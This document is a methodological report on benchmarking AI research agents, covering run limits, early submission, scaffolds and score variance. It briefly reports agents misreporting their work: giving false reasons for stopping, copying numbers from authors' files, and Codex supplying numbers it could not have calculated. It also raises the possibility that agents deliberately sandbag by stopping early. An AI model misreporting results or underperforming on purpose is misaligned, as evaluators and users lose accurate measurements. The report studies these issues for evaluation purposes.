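Running every model in two or three scaffolds is a much better way to compare models than using only one, because it makes a mismatch like GPT-5.4's obvious. This is practical on CORE-Bench, where the tasks are short. On PaperBench, every extra scaffold means another set of 12-hour runs for each model, plus the cost of grading them. The CORE-Bench researchers ask AI companies to take the much easier step of naming the scaffold whenever they publish a score, which they say most companies don't do.

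## Limits on time, steps, tokens and compute

An agent's score also depends on how much work the evaluator lets it do. Evaluators can limit hours, steps, tokens, money or GPU-hours. The choice matters because an agent may use little of one resource and a lot of another.

### What each limit counts

Suppose an agent replies 400 times during a run and the model takes 30 seconds over each reply, for a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. The agent's commands take another 8 hours, mostly to train a network on one GPU. The run lasts 11 hours and 20 minutes, just within the 12-hour limit that Starace and colleagues chose for practical reasons. If the model ran on servers half as fast, the replies would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the limit would end the run with 2 hours and 40 minutes of work left.

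A wall-clock limit penalises a model whose provider has slow servers. It also penalises long training jobs, which gives an agent a reason to run a smaller experiment than the paper's. But it is simple and resembles a real deadline.

Under a step limit, the same run uses 400 steps on either set of servers. Training a network for eight hours and listing a folder each count as one step, which favours agents that do a lot with each command. The scaffold also matters if each reply counts as a step, because BasicAgent allows one tool call per reply and Faraday can make several. PaperBench's instructions to the agent have a space for a step limit next to the time limit, so an evaluator can set both.

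Token limits restrict long reasoning but not time spent waiting, and their effect depends on which tokens count. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can match or beat published results on 90 scientific problems from papers in Nature-family journals without seeing the papers' methods. Claude Opus 4.7 read an average of 24.25 million tokens per run and wrote about 179,000. Because output was less than 1% of the total, a limit on all tokens would mainly have restricted how often the model reread its own history, while a limit on output alone would have restricted its reasoning and code. Falck and colleagues limit each of Faraday's replies to 16,000 tokens, and a longer reply ends the run.

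A money limit lets a cheap model do more work than an expensive one. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent $10 for model queries, which bought about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens from GPT-5. At the prices behind Opus 4.7's runs in *NatureBench*, which cost $21.65 on average, $10 would have bought roughly a quarter as much. A money limit is reasonable for deciding which agent to buy, since customers pay these prices too. It is less suitable for tracking what a model can do, because a price cut could raise the score of an unchanged model.

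A limit on GPU-hours restricts an agent's experiments but not the reasoning it does without a GPU. RECLAIM counts the number of GPUs and how long the agent holds them, whether or not a program is using them, so holding four GPUs for two hours uses eight GPU-hours. An agent that reads the paper while holding a GPU uses up its grant, but once it releases the GPU it can keep reasoning without using any more. This makes sense for a benchmark in which GPUs were 78% of the total cost. However, the evaluator has to estimate how much computing each paper needs, and Salunkhe and colleagues could take only 20 of their 100 estimates directly from the papers.

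### What the clock includes

Two evaluations with the same time limit can allow different amounts of work if they count time differently. Starace and colleagues counted the time the agent's programs spent running, but not the time the scaffold spent retrying failed queries to the model. Queries usually failed because of server errors or the provider's rate limit. Without this rule, an agent would have lost working time whenever its provider was overloaded.

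The rule solves only part of the problem, since a slow but successful reply still uses up time. It also didn't help Starace and colleagues test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had to leave out because Anthropic's rate limits prevented them from completing the runs. In Falck and colleagues' scaffold, by contrast, an error in querying the model ends the run.

Running programs can take up most of a run's time. In a sample of 200 *PaperBenchX* runs by four models, simulations took between 52% and 63% of the time. A faster processor could shorten the simulations a lot, but a faster model would not.

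*NatureBench* pauses the time limit while it scores a submission. Agents can submit as often as they like and use the scores to improve their work, so scoring could otherwise take up much of their time. On one genetics task, GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions. If each had taken one minute to score and that time had counted, scoring alone would have used up the four-hour limit.

The agent in *NatureBench* can also check how much time it has left. In PaperBench, the instructions gave the agent's total time and said that a good solution would probably need all of it, but Starace and colleagues found that no agent planned well for the time available.

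### The limits in use

Falck and colleagues call their set of figure-reproduction tasks Replica. Its limits are the tightest of the six benchmarks below:

| Benchmark | Limit on one run | GPU | Same limit for every task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 12 hours | One A10 | Yes |
| *PaperBenchX* | 4 to 72 hours, median 7 | Depends on the task | No |
| RECLAIM | Up to 96 H100-hours | The agent chooses how many | No |
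| ResearchGym | 12 hours and $10, or 24 hours and $20 | One A100 | Yes |
| *NatureBench* | 4 hours | None, or one of three models, depending on the task | Yes |
| Replica | 1 hour | One seventh of an H200 | Yes |

ResearchGym's smaller limits applied to the main agent, built on GPT-5, and the larger ones to Claude Code and Codex.

*PaperBenchX* gives its longer time limits to tasks with slow software. Among the 12 public tasks, the three that simulate radio hardware allow 24, 48 and 72 hours. The five that simulate light allow between five and seven hours, and a robot navigation task allows 18 hours.

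An agent in Replica gets the equivalent of about nine minutes on a whole GPU, several hundred times less than the largest compute allowance in RECLAIM. The agent usually has to scale the experiment down, and a fifth of its score depends on how well it uses the available compute. An agent could therefore do well in Replica by designing a sensible small experiment, while RECLAIM requires it to reach the number reported in the paper.

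### What o1 did with 36 hours

To measure the effect of a time limit, Starace and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 for 36 hours in the scaffold that prevented it from ending a run early. They saved its work every hour and graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. On the four papers that people also attempted, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour and then largely levelled off.

On the benchmark as a whole, tripling the time limit made little difference:

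| Part of the score | 12-hour limit | 36-hour limit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication score | 24.4% | 26.0% | +1.6 |
| Code development | 43.3% | 42.4% | −0.9 |
| Execution | 4.5% | 7.4% | +2.9 |
| Result match | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.4 |

The rise in the replication score is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is very small for an extra 24 hours. The drop in the code development score could easily be due to chance. All of the improvement came from running the code and matching results, where extra time should help, since o1 had already written most of its code. Even so, the execution figures are uncertain because they are based on only two or three repeats, and the gain of 2.9 points is only about one and a half times its standard error.

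Starace and colleagues suggest that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it afterwards. These 2025 results are for a model from December 2024, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would use the extra time. A model that can find its own mistakes and run longer experiments might gain much more between hours 12 and 36.

When saved versions are graded, an agent's score one hour into a long run could also be slightly lower than its score in a run limited to one hour. An agent that expects to have 36 hours may spend the first hour reading and laying groundwork. If it knew it had only one hour, it might write a simple working script first.

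### The comparison with human researchers

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They chose four papers and collected three independent attempts at each. Participants were assigned to the papers they felt most confident about and worked part-time over four weeks. They recorded their hours on a timesheet, including any time when their computer ran experiments unattended. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

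On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours, so this comparison excludes that paper.

o1 was ahead at first. People's scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1's only after 24 hours. An evaluator who stopped everyone at six hours would have concluded that o1 was better at this work than researchers with PhD-level training. The main experiment's 12-hour limit also falls before the point where people took the lead.

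This comparison favours the people in some ways. The human score uses the best of three attempts, while o1's appears to be an average. With a 12-hour limit, o1 averaged 24.4% over all 20 papers, but taking the best of its three runs on each paper gives 29.8%. Adjusting for a difference of about five points would still leave people well ahead on the three papers, although three papers are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

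The participants could also use ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and other AI assistants, so the comparison was between o1 alone and people who could work with AI. Their recorded hours are not quite equivalent to an agent's, because a person who records 48 hours over several weeks can think about a problem between sessions without recording that time.

The human participants' best attempts met 72.4% of the weighted code development requirements, but only 20.4% of the execution requirements and 8.9% of the result match requirements. Forty-eight hours on one GPU may have been too little to reproduce most of the results, even for a very good researcher.

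### More time and money in ResearchGym

Garikaparthi and colleagues found a similar levelling off with the newer GPT-5. Their five tasks are less like reproduction, because the agent gets a paper's data, evaluation code and baseline methods but has to invent a better method. The agent made most of its gains early and usually stopped improving after about nine hours.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the best of three runs on each task, giving it another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. This is evidence that a higher limit is not enough on its own, but the best runs also had the least room to improve. A run that had stopped halfway through a promising experiment might have gained more from the extension.

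Some runs in ResearchGym did need more time or money. In one test, the researchers told the agent the main idea of the withheld method for a continual learning task, in which a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The agent implemented the idea faithfully but ran out of time after completing five of the ten experiments. On a task about matching images with text, the main experiment used an average of $9.66 of the $10 budget, leaving almost nothing for the others.

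In other runs, the agent wasted time. Using a version of the scaffold that let it run several experiments at once, it started three training jobs for a robot-control task and saw that their logs were empty. It assumed that the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes, a mistake that a longer time limit would not have prevented. It scored zero on that task.

### Comparisons across agents and tasks

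The ten agents in *PaperBenchX* differed a lot in how long they worked. A turn here is one exchange between the model and its scaffold:

| Agent | Average score | Average turns | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 349 | 6.0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 113 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | 58.0% | 112 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 238 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 259 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 186 | 5.8 |
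| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 234 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 373 | 6.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 291 | 6.8 |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 197 | 4.9 |

Score correlates very weakly with turns (r = −0.14) and weakly with hours (about −0.2). With only ten agents, neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with turns runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative to a fairly strong positive relationship.

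Even a precise correlation between run length and score across agents would not show how more time would affect any one agent's score. Suppose a strong agent scores 50% after 100 turns and would reach 60% after 200, while a weaker agent scores 30% after 200 turns and 40% after 400. If the strong agent stops after 100 turns and the weaker one after 400, the weaker agent has the lower score despite taking more turns, although both agents improve with more turns.

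Weaker agents often need more turns to recover from their mistakes, so a long run can still end with a low score. On the smartphone antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%, while GPT-6 Astra took 187 turns and scored 43.5%. DeepSeek might have scored even lower if it had stopped after 187 turns, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra turns hurt it. To measure their effect, an evaluator would have to grade the same agent's work at several points, as Starace and colleagues did with o1.

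Differences between tasks can mislead in the same way. In RECLAIM, papers with larger GPU-hour grants had lower average scores for all four agents. The larger grants are unlikely to have caused this, since the agents left most of their GPU time unused. Salunkhe and colleagues think these papers were harder to reproduce because they more often require a full training run.

*NatureBench* has more direct evidence that agents can run out of time. In its analysis of 900 runs by ten agents, about two thirds of the runs failed to match the published result or produced no valid score. It attributes 24.4% of those failures mainly to a lack of budget or time, which is about 150 runs, or one in six of all runs. Choosing the wrong method was a more common cause, at 45.1%.

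In one of the runs that timed out, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict the products of chemical reactions. It built a neural network with 24 million parameters, and training it took much of the four-hour limit. Its first valid predictions were correct for 13.7% of reactions. A better procedure for generating answers from the same network raised this to 58.5%, still far below the published 90.8%. The approach was reasonable but needed more training than the limit allowed.

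The 24.4% figure comes from examining failed runs, so it does not show how many would have succeeded with more time. Some agents might have gone on to make other mistakes. On the other hand, a short limit can lead an agent to choose a quick but unsuitable method, and the failure might then be attributed to the method instead of the limit.

A check of the benchmark's tasks gives a better idea of how a four-hour limit affects reproduction. The researchers gave two models the original papers and told them to follow the published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks, compared with 41 when it had no papers and could choose its own methods. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21 tasks, compared with 29 without the papers, and the number of tasks on which it produced no result rose from one to 29.

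The models did worse with more information because, according to *NatureBench*, the published methods needed heavier training and more complicated software than the methods the models chose themselves. Four hours can be enough to find a method that works but not to reproduce a particular one.

Lack of time seems to matter more in *NatureBench* than in RECLAIM, which may be due to how their limits were set. Salunkhe and colleagues matched each allowance to the experiment, while *NatureBench* gives every task four hours. In *PaperBenchX*, an expert also checks that each experiment can finish within its task's limits. A single limit for all tasks is easier to explain and administer, but some of the failures it causes will reflect the size of the experiment more than the agent's ability.

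### The cost of a full PaperBench evaluation

Long runs are expensive. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour run with o1 costs $400 in model queries and that grading it costs another $66. The cost of testing one model on the full benchmark is therefore:

| Evaluation | Agent runs | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, one run | $400 | $66 | $466 |
| 20 papers, one run each | $8,000 | $1,320 | $9,320 |
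| 20 papers, three runs each | $24,000 | $3,960 | $27,960 |

These totals leave out the cost of the GPUs and anything the agents spend from their $1,000 of OpenAI credit. They are also based on prices from early 2025, and a newer model could cost much more or much less.

At the same hourly cost, a 36-hour run with o1 would cost about $1,200. One pass over the 20 papers would cost $16,000 more than with the 12-hour limit, for a gain of 1.6 points. Grading saved versions of a run is a much cheaper way to study the effect of time. Five gradings cost $330, less than one additional 12-hour run.

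With runs half as long, one pass over the 20 papers in the Code-Dev variant would cost about $4,200, including $200 for grading. Starace and colleagues suggest that even shorter runs might be enough, because o1 levelled off early. Shorter runs would save money with a model like o1, but they would miss the progress of any agent that keeps improving after the first few hours.

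## Early submission and its effect on measured performance

A run limit has no effect if the agent stops before reaching it. Starace and colleagues read several agent logs from PaperBench's main experiment and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently ended its run early.

This happened even though they had renamed the submission tool and told the models to keep working until time ran out. In the system prompt, they also told the models not to end the task without code that could reproduce every metric, figure, table and finding in the paper.

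### The reasons the models gave

When the models stopped, they usually claimed to have finished the whole replication or to have hit a problem they couldn't solve. In an appendix, however, Starace and colleagues report that most of the time the models claimed their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

The instructions did not ask for that, but it is easy to see where a model could have got the idea:

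| Could encourage an early stop | Should discourage one |
|---|---|
| Replicate as many of the core contributions as possible in the time allowed | Use all the time available, unless you have reproduced all the core contributions |
| You may not be able to complete everything | A good solution should need the full time limit |
| Don't worry if you fail to reproduce some parts completely | Don't stop until you have reproduced the core contributions |
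| You will get partial credit for the parts that are correct | Replicate the whole paper, not one part or a minimal example |

The passages on the left explain how the grader treats unfinished work, and those on the right tell the agent when to stop, so they don't contradict each other. But a model that had written code for one experiment might take the promise of partial credit as permission to stop. The instructions also let an agent stop once it has reproduced all the core contributions, and the agent has to judge whether it has done so without seeing the rubric.

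A model's explanation for stopping is weak evidence of the cause, since models can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. Starace and colleagues do not report how often models gave each explanation or when the runs ended. A simple test would be to delete the sentences about partial credit and see whether the models still stopped early.

### IterativeAgent

Starace and colleagues based their second scaffold, IterativeAgent, on BasicAgent. It has no tool for ending the run, so the loop continues until the time limit. Every query includes an instruction to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold also sends a message that the model has plenty of time and should start with the most important parts.

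IterativeAgent's system prompt also leaves out the reminder to replicate the whole paper and the instruction to check that reproduce.sh works, and it adds advice about keeping the codebase tidy.

The new scaffold helped both of the OpenAI models that they tested and hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model and scaffold | Replication score | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
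| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

o1's average score rose on all 20 papers, so its gain doesn't depend on a few lucky runs. o3-mini's score more than tripled, although over a third of that gain came from a single paper. Claude's average fell on 14 of the 20 papers.

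All of o1's gain came from writing more code. Its code development score more than doubled, while its execution score fell by less than its standard error. It matched none of the papers' results with either scaffold. Early submission may have lowered o1's replication score by up to 11 points, but there is no sign that it kept o1 from reproducing any results.

IterativeAgent's new system prompt may have limited the execution score, because execution leaves depend on reproduce.sh and the prompt no longer included an instruction to check that script. The effect may have been small, since the task instructions still stressed the script's importance.

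### The missing experiment

IterativeAgent differs from BasicAgent in two main ways: the model can't end the run, and the prompts are different. Starace and colleagues tested two of the four possible combinations. For o1, the scores were:

| | BasicAgent's prompts | IterativeAgent's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model can end the run | 13.2% | Not tested |
| The model cannot end the run | Not tested | 24.4% |

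These scores can't show how much of o1's 11-point gain came from longer runs. Claude didn't often stop early in BasicAgent, so losing the end tool should have made little difference to it, and most of its five-point fall probably came from the new prompts. If the prompts can lower Claude's score that much, they could also account for a good part of o1's gain.

Starace and colleagues also concluded that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspected that Claude could beat o1's 24.4% with a version of BasicAgent changed only to prevent it from stopping early. That seems optimistic, because Claude rarely stopped early, so the change should make little difference, and it would need to gain more than three points.

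An evaluator could run the missing experiment by removing only BasicAgent's end tool and the prompt sentence that mentions it. The scaffold would also need a neutral message, such as "please continue", for replies without a tool call. If o1 scored 22% in this version, preventing early endings would account for about nine points of the 11-point gain. If it scored 15%, most of the gain would have to come from the new prompts or from the two changes working together.

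It would also be useful to test the other untried combination, the new prompts with the end tool still available. Starace and colleagues found that asking models for only the next step made them much less likely to finish early. If o1 did almost as well with the end tool as without it, there would be no need to force it to continue.

At early-2025 prices, filling one of these gaps for o1 would cost up to about $28,000 for three runs per paper. PaperBench Code-Dev would be a cheaper place to start, since o1's gain was all in code.

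### RECLAIM's design and results

RECLAIM (Salunkhe and colleagues, September 2026) provides more recent evidence. It records how much GPU time each agent uses, and therefore how much of the granted time was left when a run ended.

Salunkhe and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A classifier agent checked whether outsiders could get each paper's code, data and model weights. The researchers then checked the evidence for each of 200 suitable papers by hand and selected 100. They kept the three tiers almost equal in size so they could measure success in each with similar precision.

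For each paper, the researchers chose the experiment that needed the least compute but still supported the central claim. They gave the agent the number to reproduce, but it had to work out the experiment's settings from the paper. They allowed 8, 32 or 96 hours, based on their estimate of the H100-hours the experiment needed. The agent also had at most 300 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and any tool calls it contains.

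The four agents each attempted every paper once:

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All (100) | GPU-hours used, share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 | 26.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 | 15.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 | 10.4% |

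The agents differed more in how often they got at least a partial result than in how often they succeeded. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a partial result on about two thirds of the papers, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 27%.

The agents that used more of their GPU time also reproduced more papers. Ability could explain both results, because a stronger agent gets more experiments ready to run on a GPU. The weaker agents therefore might not have done better by using more of their GPU time.

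A run can end with GPU time unused even when the agent didn't choose to stop. This happens if the agent reaches the round limit, hits an unrecoverable error, or fills its context window and the scaffold can't shorten the history enough. A run also ends whenever the model replies without a tool call, which can happen by accident.

RECLAIM's instructions also differ from PaperBench's. Salunkhe and colleagues told agents to spend only what the experiment needed and not to add trials or use larger models just to use up the grant. But agents were also told not to stop with some of the grant left if they had thought of a specific fix and not yet tried it. An agent that reproduced the number with 5% of its grant and then stopped was following these instructions.

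### Two averages for unused GPU time

Salunkhe and colleagues report that failed runs used 29% of their grants on average, and that all 400 runs together used 1,888 of 10,208 H100-hours, or 18.5%. The two figures are consistent because they weight the runs differently.

Suppose one run uses 4 of its 8 allowed hours and another uses 4.8 of its 96. The runs use 50% and 5% of their time limits, an average of 27.5%. Together they use 8.8 of 104 hours, or 8.5%. Adding the hours together gives much more weight to the run with the longer limit.

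The same thing happens in RECLAIM because the agents used very little of the largest grants. The hours in this table are averages per agent:

| Grant per paper | Papers | Hours granted | Estimated hours needed | Hours used | Used, share of grant | Used, share of estimated need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 59 | 472 | 80 | 164 | 34.7% | 205% |
| 32 hours | 29 | 928 | 427 | 237 | 25.5% | 55% |
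| 96 hours | 12 | 1,152 | 647 | 71 | 6.2% | 11% |
| All | 100 | 2,552 | 1,154 | 472 | 18.5% | 41% |

If every run counts equally, the average share used is:

0.59 × 34.7% + 0.29 × 25.5% + 0.12 × 6.2% = 28.6%

The 12 papers with the largest grants make up 12% of the runs but 45% of the granted hours. If every granted hour counts equally, the result is:

0.185 × 34.7% + 0.364 × 25.5% + 0.451 × 6.2% = 18.5%

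The 28.6% includes the successful runs and is almost the same as the 29% for failed runs alone, so successful runs must have used a similar share, about 27%. Leaving much of the grant unused does not by itself show that an agent gave up too soon.

On papers with 8-hour grants, the agents used about twice the GPU hours they were estimated to need. This is plausible because they also needed GPU time for tests and failed attempts, and the time they held a GPU while reasoning counted too. On papers with 96-hour grants, they used only 11% of the estimate, and just one of the 48 runs reproduced its result.

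Most of those 48 runs probably stopped before completing the experiment. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be about nine times too high for the agents to have done all the necessary computing.

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that compute does not limit reproduction in RECLAIM. The agents did leave most of their GPU-hours unused, but the size of an experiment could still deter an agent. An agent that avoids a 60-hour training run and tries something smaller will have plenty of compute left, even though the length of the run may be why it failed.

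### How RECLAIM's runs failed

To find out what went wrong, Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read each run and assign it one main outcome or cause of failure. This table compares the two strongest agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, with the other two:

| Outcome or main failure | Two strongest agents | Two weakest agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 49 | 23 | 72 |
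| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 53 | 23 | 76 |
| Rebuilt a method without checking it against the paper | 20 | 43 | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| Tested the wrong model, dataset or other material | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| Stopped before producing any number | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Could not get the software working | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 7 | 6 | 13 |
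| Reported a number from the authors' files | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No label | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The table has 72 reproductions instead of 73 because the language model labelled one confirmed reproduction as a test of the wrong material.

The most common failure, apart from running the right experiment and missing the target, was rebuilding a method without checking it. A paper usually reports results for a simpler baseline as well as for its new method, so an agent can test its code by reproducing the baseline first. On one paper about recognising rare kinds of object in images, MiniMax-M2.7's baseline reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The agent could see the gap but still built the new method on the faulty baseline. Its best result was 40.8%, compared with a target of 65.9%.

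The agent had enough GPU time to train the baseline many times while looking for the mistake. That experiment needed an estimated 0.11 H100-hours, and the agent had been granted eight.

The clearest cases of stopping short are the 13 runs in which the agent never started the experiment. It spent its rounds reading, downloading and looking around, and left most of its GPU time unused. Ten of the 13 runs were in the Reimplement tier, where the agent had no code to run. These failures were about as common among the strongest agents as among the weakest, but 13 runs are too few to show a trend.

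Some agents may also have stopped because they wrongly thought they had succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7, whose claims of success were mostly wrong, used the smallest share of its grant. An agent that thinks it has finished has little reason to look for mistakes, so better self-assessment might reduce early submission as well as false claims.

### When stopping early costs something

Stopping early is harmless if more work would add nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to reproduce the results of TabDPT, a model for tabular data. The authors' evaluation script crashed on five datasets, so the agent found the fault, fixed it and checked the fix on all five. Its four main results were within 0.002 of the paper's. It was right to stop there, after using 94 of its 300 rounds and 4 of its 32 GPU-hours.

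Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing how it behaves. Agents submitted before using half of their token limit in 97.4% of runs, and they tended to submit once the tests they could see had passed. Whether that was too early depends on how much of the program those tests covered.

The best way to find out is to resume runs that ended early and grade the work both times:

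1. When the agent ends its run, save its files, the state of its sandbox and the full history, and grade the submission as usual.
2. Restart the agent from that point with the rest of its budget and a fixed, neutral message.
3. When the budget runs out, rerun the new submission on a fresh machine and grade it with the same judge.

The cost of stopping early is then the difference between the two scores:

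cost = score after resuming − score at the first stop

To find the effect on the benchmark's average, an evaluator would average the points gained by resuming across all runs, counting zero for runs that used their whole budget. If 40 of 60 runs stop early and their scores rise by an average of 6 points after resuming, early submission has lowered the benchmark's average by 40/60 × 6, or 4 points.

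If an agent's score barely changes when it continues past its first stop, the agent may have already finished, or it may have been stuck. The score at the first stop helps to separate these cases. An agent that stops at 95% has probably finished, while one that stops at 20% and stays there has reached the limit of what it can do in that scaffold. If the score falls, the agent damaged its work by continuing.

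Small differences in score may be due to chance because the judge can give the same submission different scores. Grading some of the unresumed submissions twice would show how much the scores vary. The evaluator should also resume every run that stopped early, or a random sample of them, and not only the best ones, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did in ResearchGym.

The message that restarts the agent is also a prompt. "You have nine hours left" is fairly neutral, but "your submission is incomplete" may give the agent new information. An evaluator could group the runs by the reason the agent gave for stopping. If agents submitted early because they misread the instructions, those that claimed the task was only a partial reproduction should improve more after a restart than those that were stuck.

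This kind of test is affordable. If 12 hours cost $400, resuming 20 of o1's PaperBench runs for ten hours each would cost about $6,700, plus $1,300 for the extra grading. The total is less than a third of the cost of testing a new scaffold with three runs per paper.

Starace and colleagues warn that agents may have incentives to underperform on purpose, and stopping early would be an easy way to do it. Resuming runs would not reliably detect such an agent, because it could also work badly after a restart.

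### Whether newer models still stop early

The models that often stopped early in PaperBench are now old, and some recent models can keep working for hours. In *PaperBenchX*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 averaged six to six and a half hours per task, close to the median limit of seven.

But other runs ended well before the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.3 hours on tasks that all allowed at least four, so many of its runs must have finished early. Fable 5.1 was also quicker than GPT-6 Astra and scored almost as well, so using less time did not obviously hurt its score.

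These averages don't show whether the agents stopped too soon. An agent that finished quickly may have done everything it could, or it could have gained several points by spending another hour checking its results. Validation was the weakest part of every agent's work in *PaperBenchX*, which suggests that the agents often had useful work left to do. UniPat AI also found that some agents ended their runs so early that they left nothing to grade.

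RECLAIM's agents left most of their GPU time unused, but none of them ran on Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the evidence for the best current models is indirect. These models can work for longer than o1 did in BasicAgent before ending its own run, but they often finish with time left, and these figures don't measure how many points they lose by doing so.

### Ways to prevent early submission

IterativeAgent prevents early submission by removing the end tool. Every agent then has the same working time, which makes scores easier to compare. But evaluators must pay for the full run even if the agent finished hours earlier, and they can't see whether it would stop when its work was done, which matters to anyone who wants to use it without supervision.

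An agent that can't stop may also break something that already works. This does not seem to have hurt o1 much, since its code development score was about the same with a 36-hour limit as with a 12-hour one. Letting the agent mark the version it wants graded would be a simple safeguard. The evaluator should not grade every saved version and keep the highest score, because some of that score would be luck.

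A minimum time is less strict. For example, the scaffold could refuse to end a 12-hour run in the first six hours. But an agent could run a command that does nothing until the time is up. A minimum number of GPU-hours would work even worse in RECLAIM, where holding an idle GPU counts as using it. It is also hard to choose one minimum for every paper, because RECLAIM's estimates range from almost nothing to 96 H100-hours.

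Reminding the agent of its remaining budget takes little effort and lets the agent decide when to submit. In RECLAIM, the agent sees how many rounds it has left before every reply, and how many GPU-hours remain after every GPU command. Even with these reminders, the agents used only 18.5% of their GPU-hours. The reminders may have increased usage a little, but Salunkhe and colleagues did not run the agents without them. The researchers had also told the agents not to spend GPU time unnecessarily.

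A reminder would probably work better at the moment the agent tries to stop. The scaffold could respond to the first attempt to stop by stating how much time is left and asking the agent to confirm. An agent that had finished would need only one extra reply. However, some agents might take the question as a sign to continue and fill the time with pointless changes.

The scaffold could instead require a check before it lets the agent finish. In PaperBench, it could make the agent run reproduce.sh in a fresh container, since Docker is already installed in the sandbox. The scripts ran for only a few minutes on average, so the check would use little of a 12-hour limit. It would catch missing packages and crashes, which make agents lose execution credit.

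When an agent rebuilds a method from a paper, the most useful check would be to compare the baseline result with the result reported in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues found that successful agents checked rebuilt components against the paper before using much GPU time on them. Small trial runs were a weaker sign of success, appearing in 62% of successful runs and 49% of the failed runs that had a label.

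A required check can do harm if the agent tries only to pass it. An agent told to match a published number might adjust its experiment until its result agrees, or copy the number. Similarly, when the social-science study's prompt asked agents to choose the results closest to the paper's, Codex began supplying numbers it could not have calculated. The scaffold should therefore require evidence that the check ran, but let the agent finish even if the numbers disagree.

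A required check also gives the agent help that it would not have in another scaffold, so the score is a weaker measure of what the model does unprompted. For safety decisions, it makes sense to prevent early endings or resume the runs that stop early. Someone deciding whether to use an agent unsupervised needs the score from when the agent first stopped. Resuming the runs provides both scores, which an evaluator could publish with the share of runs that ended early.

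## Repeated runs, failed runs and refusals

An agent can get very different scores on the same paper even when the evaluator changes nothing between runs. In PaperBench, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three runs on a paper about inferring which simulator settings could have produced observed data.

These scores average 45.5%, while o3-mini averaged less than 20% on every other paper. Each paper counts for a twentieth of the benchmark's average, so this one contributed 45.5 / 20 = 2.3 points of o3-mini's 8.5%. If Starace and colleagues had run o3-mini only once on each paper, this paper's contribution could have been anything from 0.7 to 3.4 points.

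The same paper also accounts for 37% of o3-mini's gain from the change of scaffold. With BasicAgent, o3-mini averaged 2.0% on it. The increase of 43.5 points on this paper adds 2.2 points to the benchmark average, out of a total gain of 5.9. Without this paper, the gain would have been 3.9 points. Chance on one paper could have exaggerated the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it, because o3-mini's average rose on 18 of the 20 papers.

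### Why identical runs diverge

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token. But the servers that run the model can round numbers slightly differently from one query to the next, which sometimes changes which token it picks.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters. They used 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on each task.

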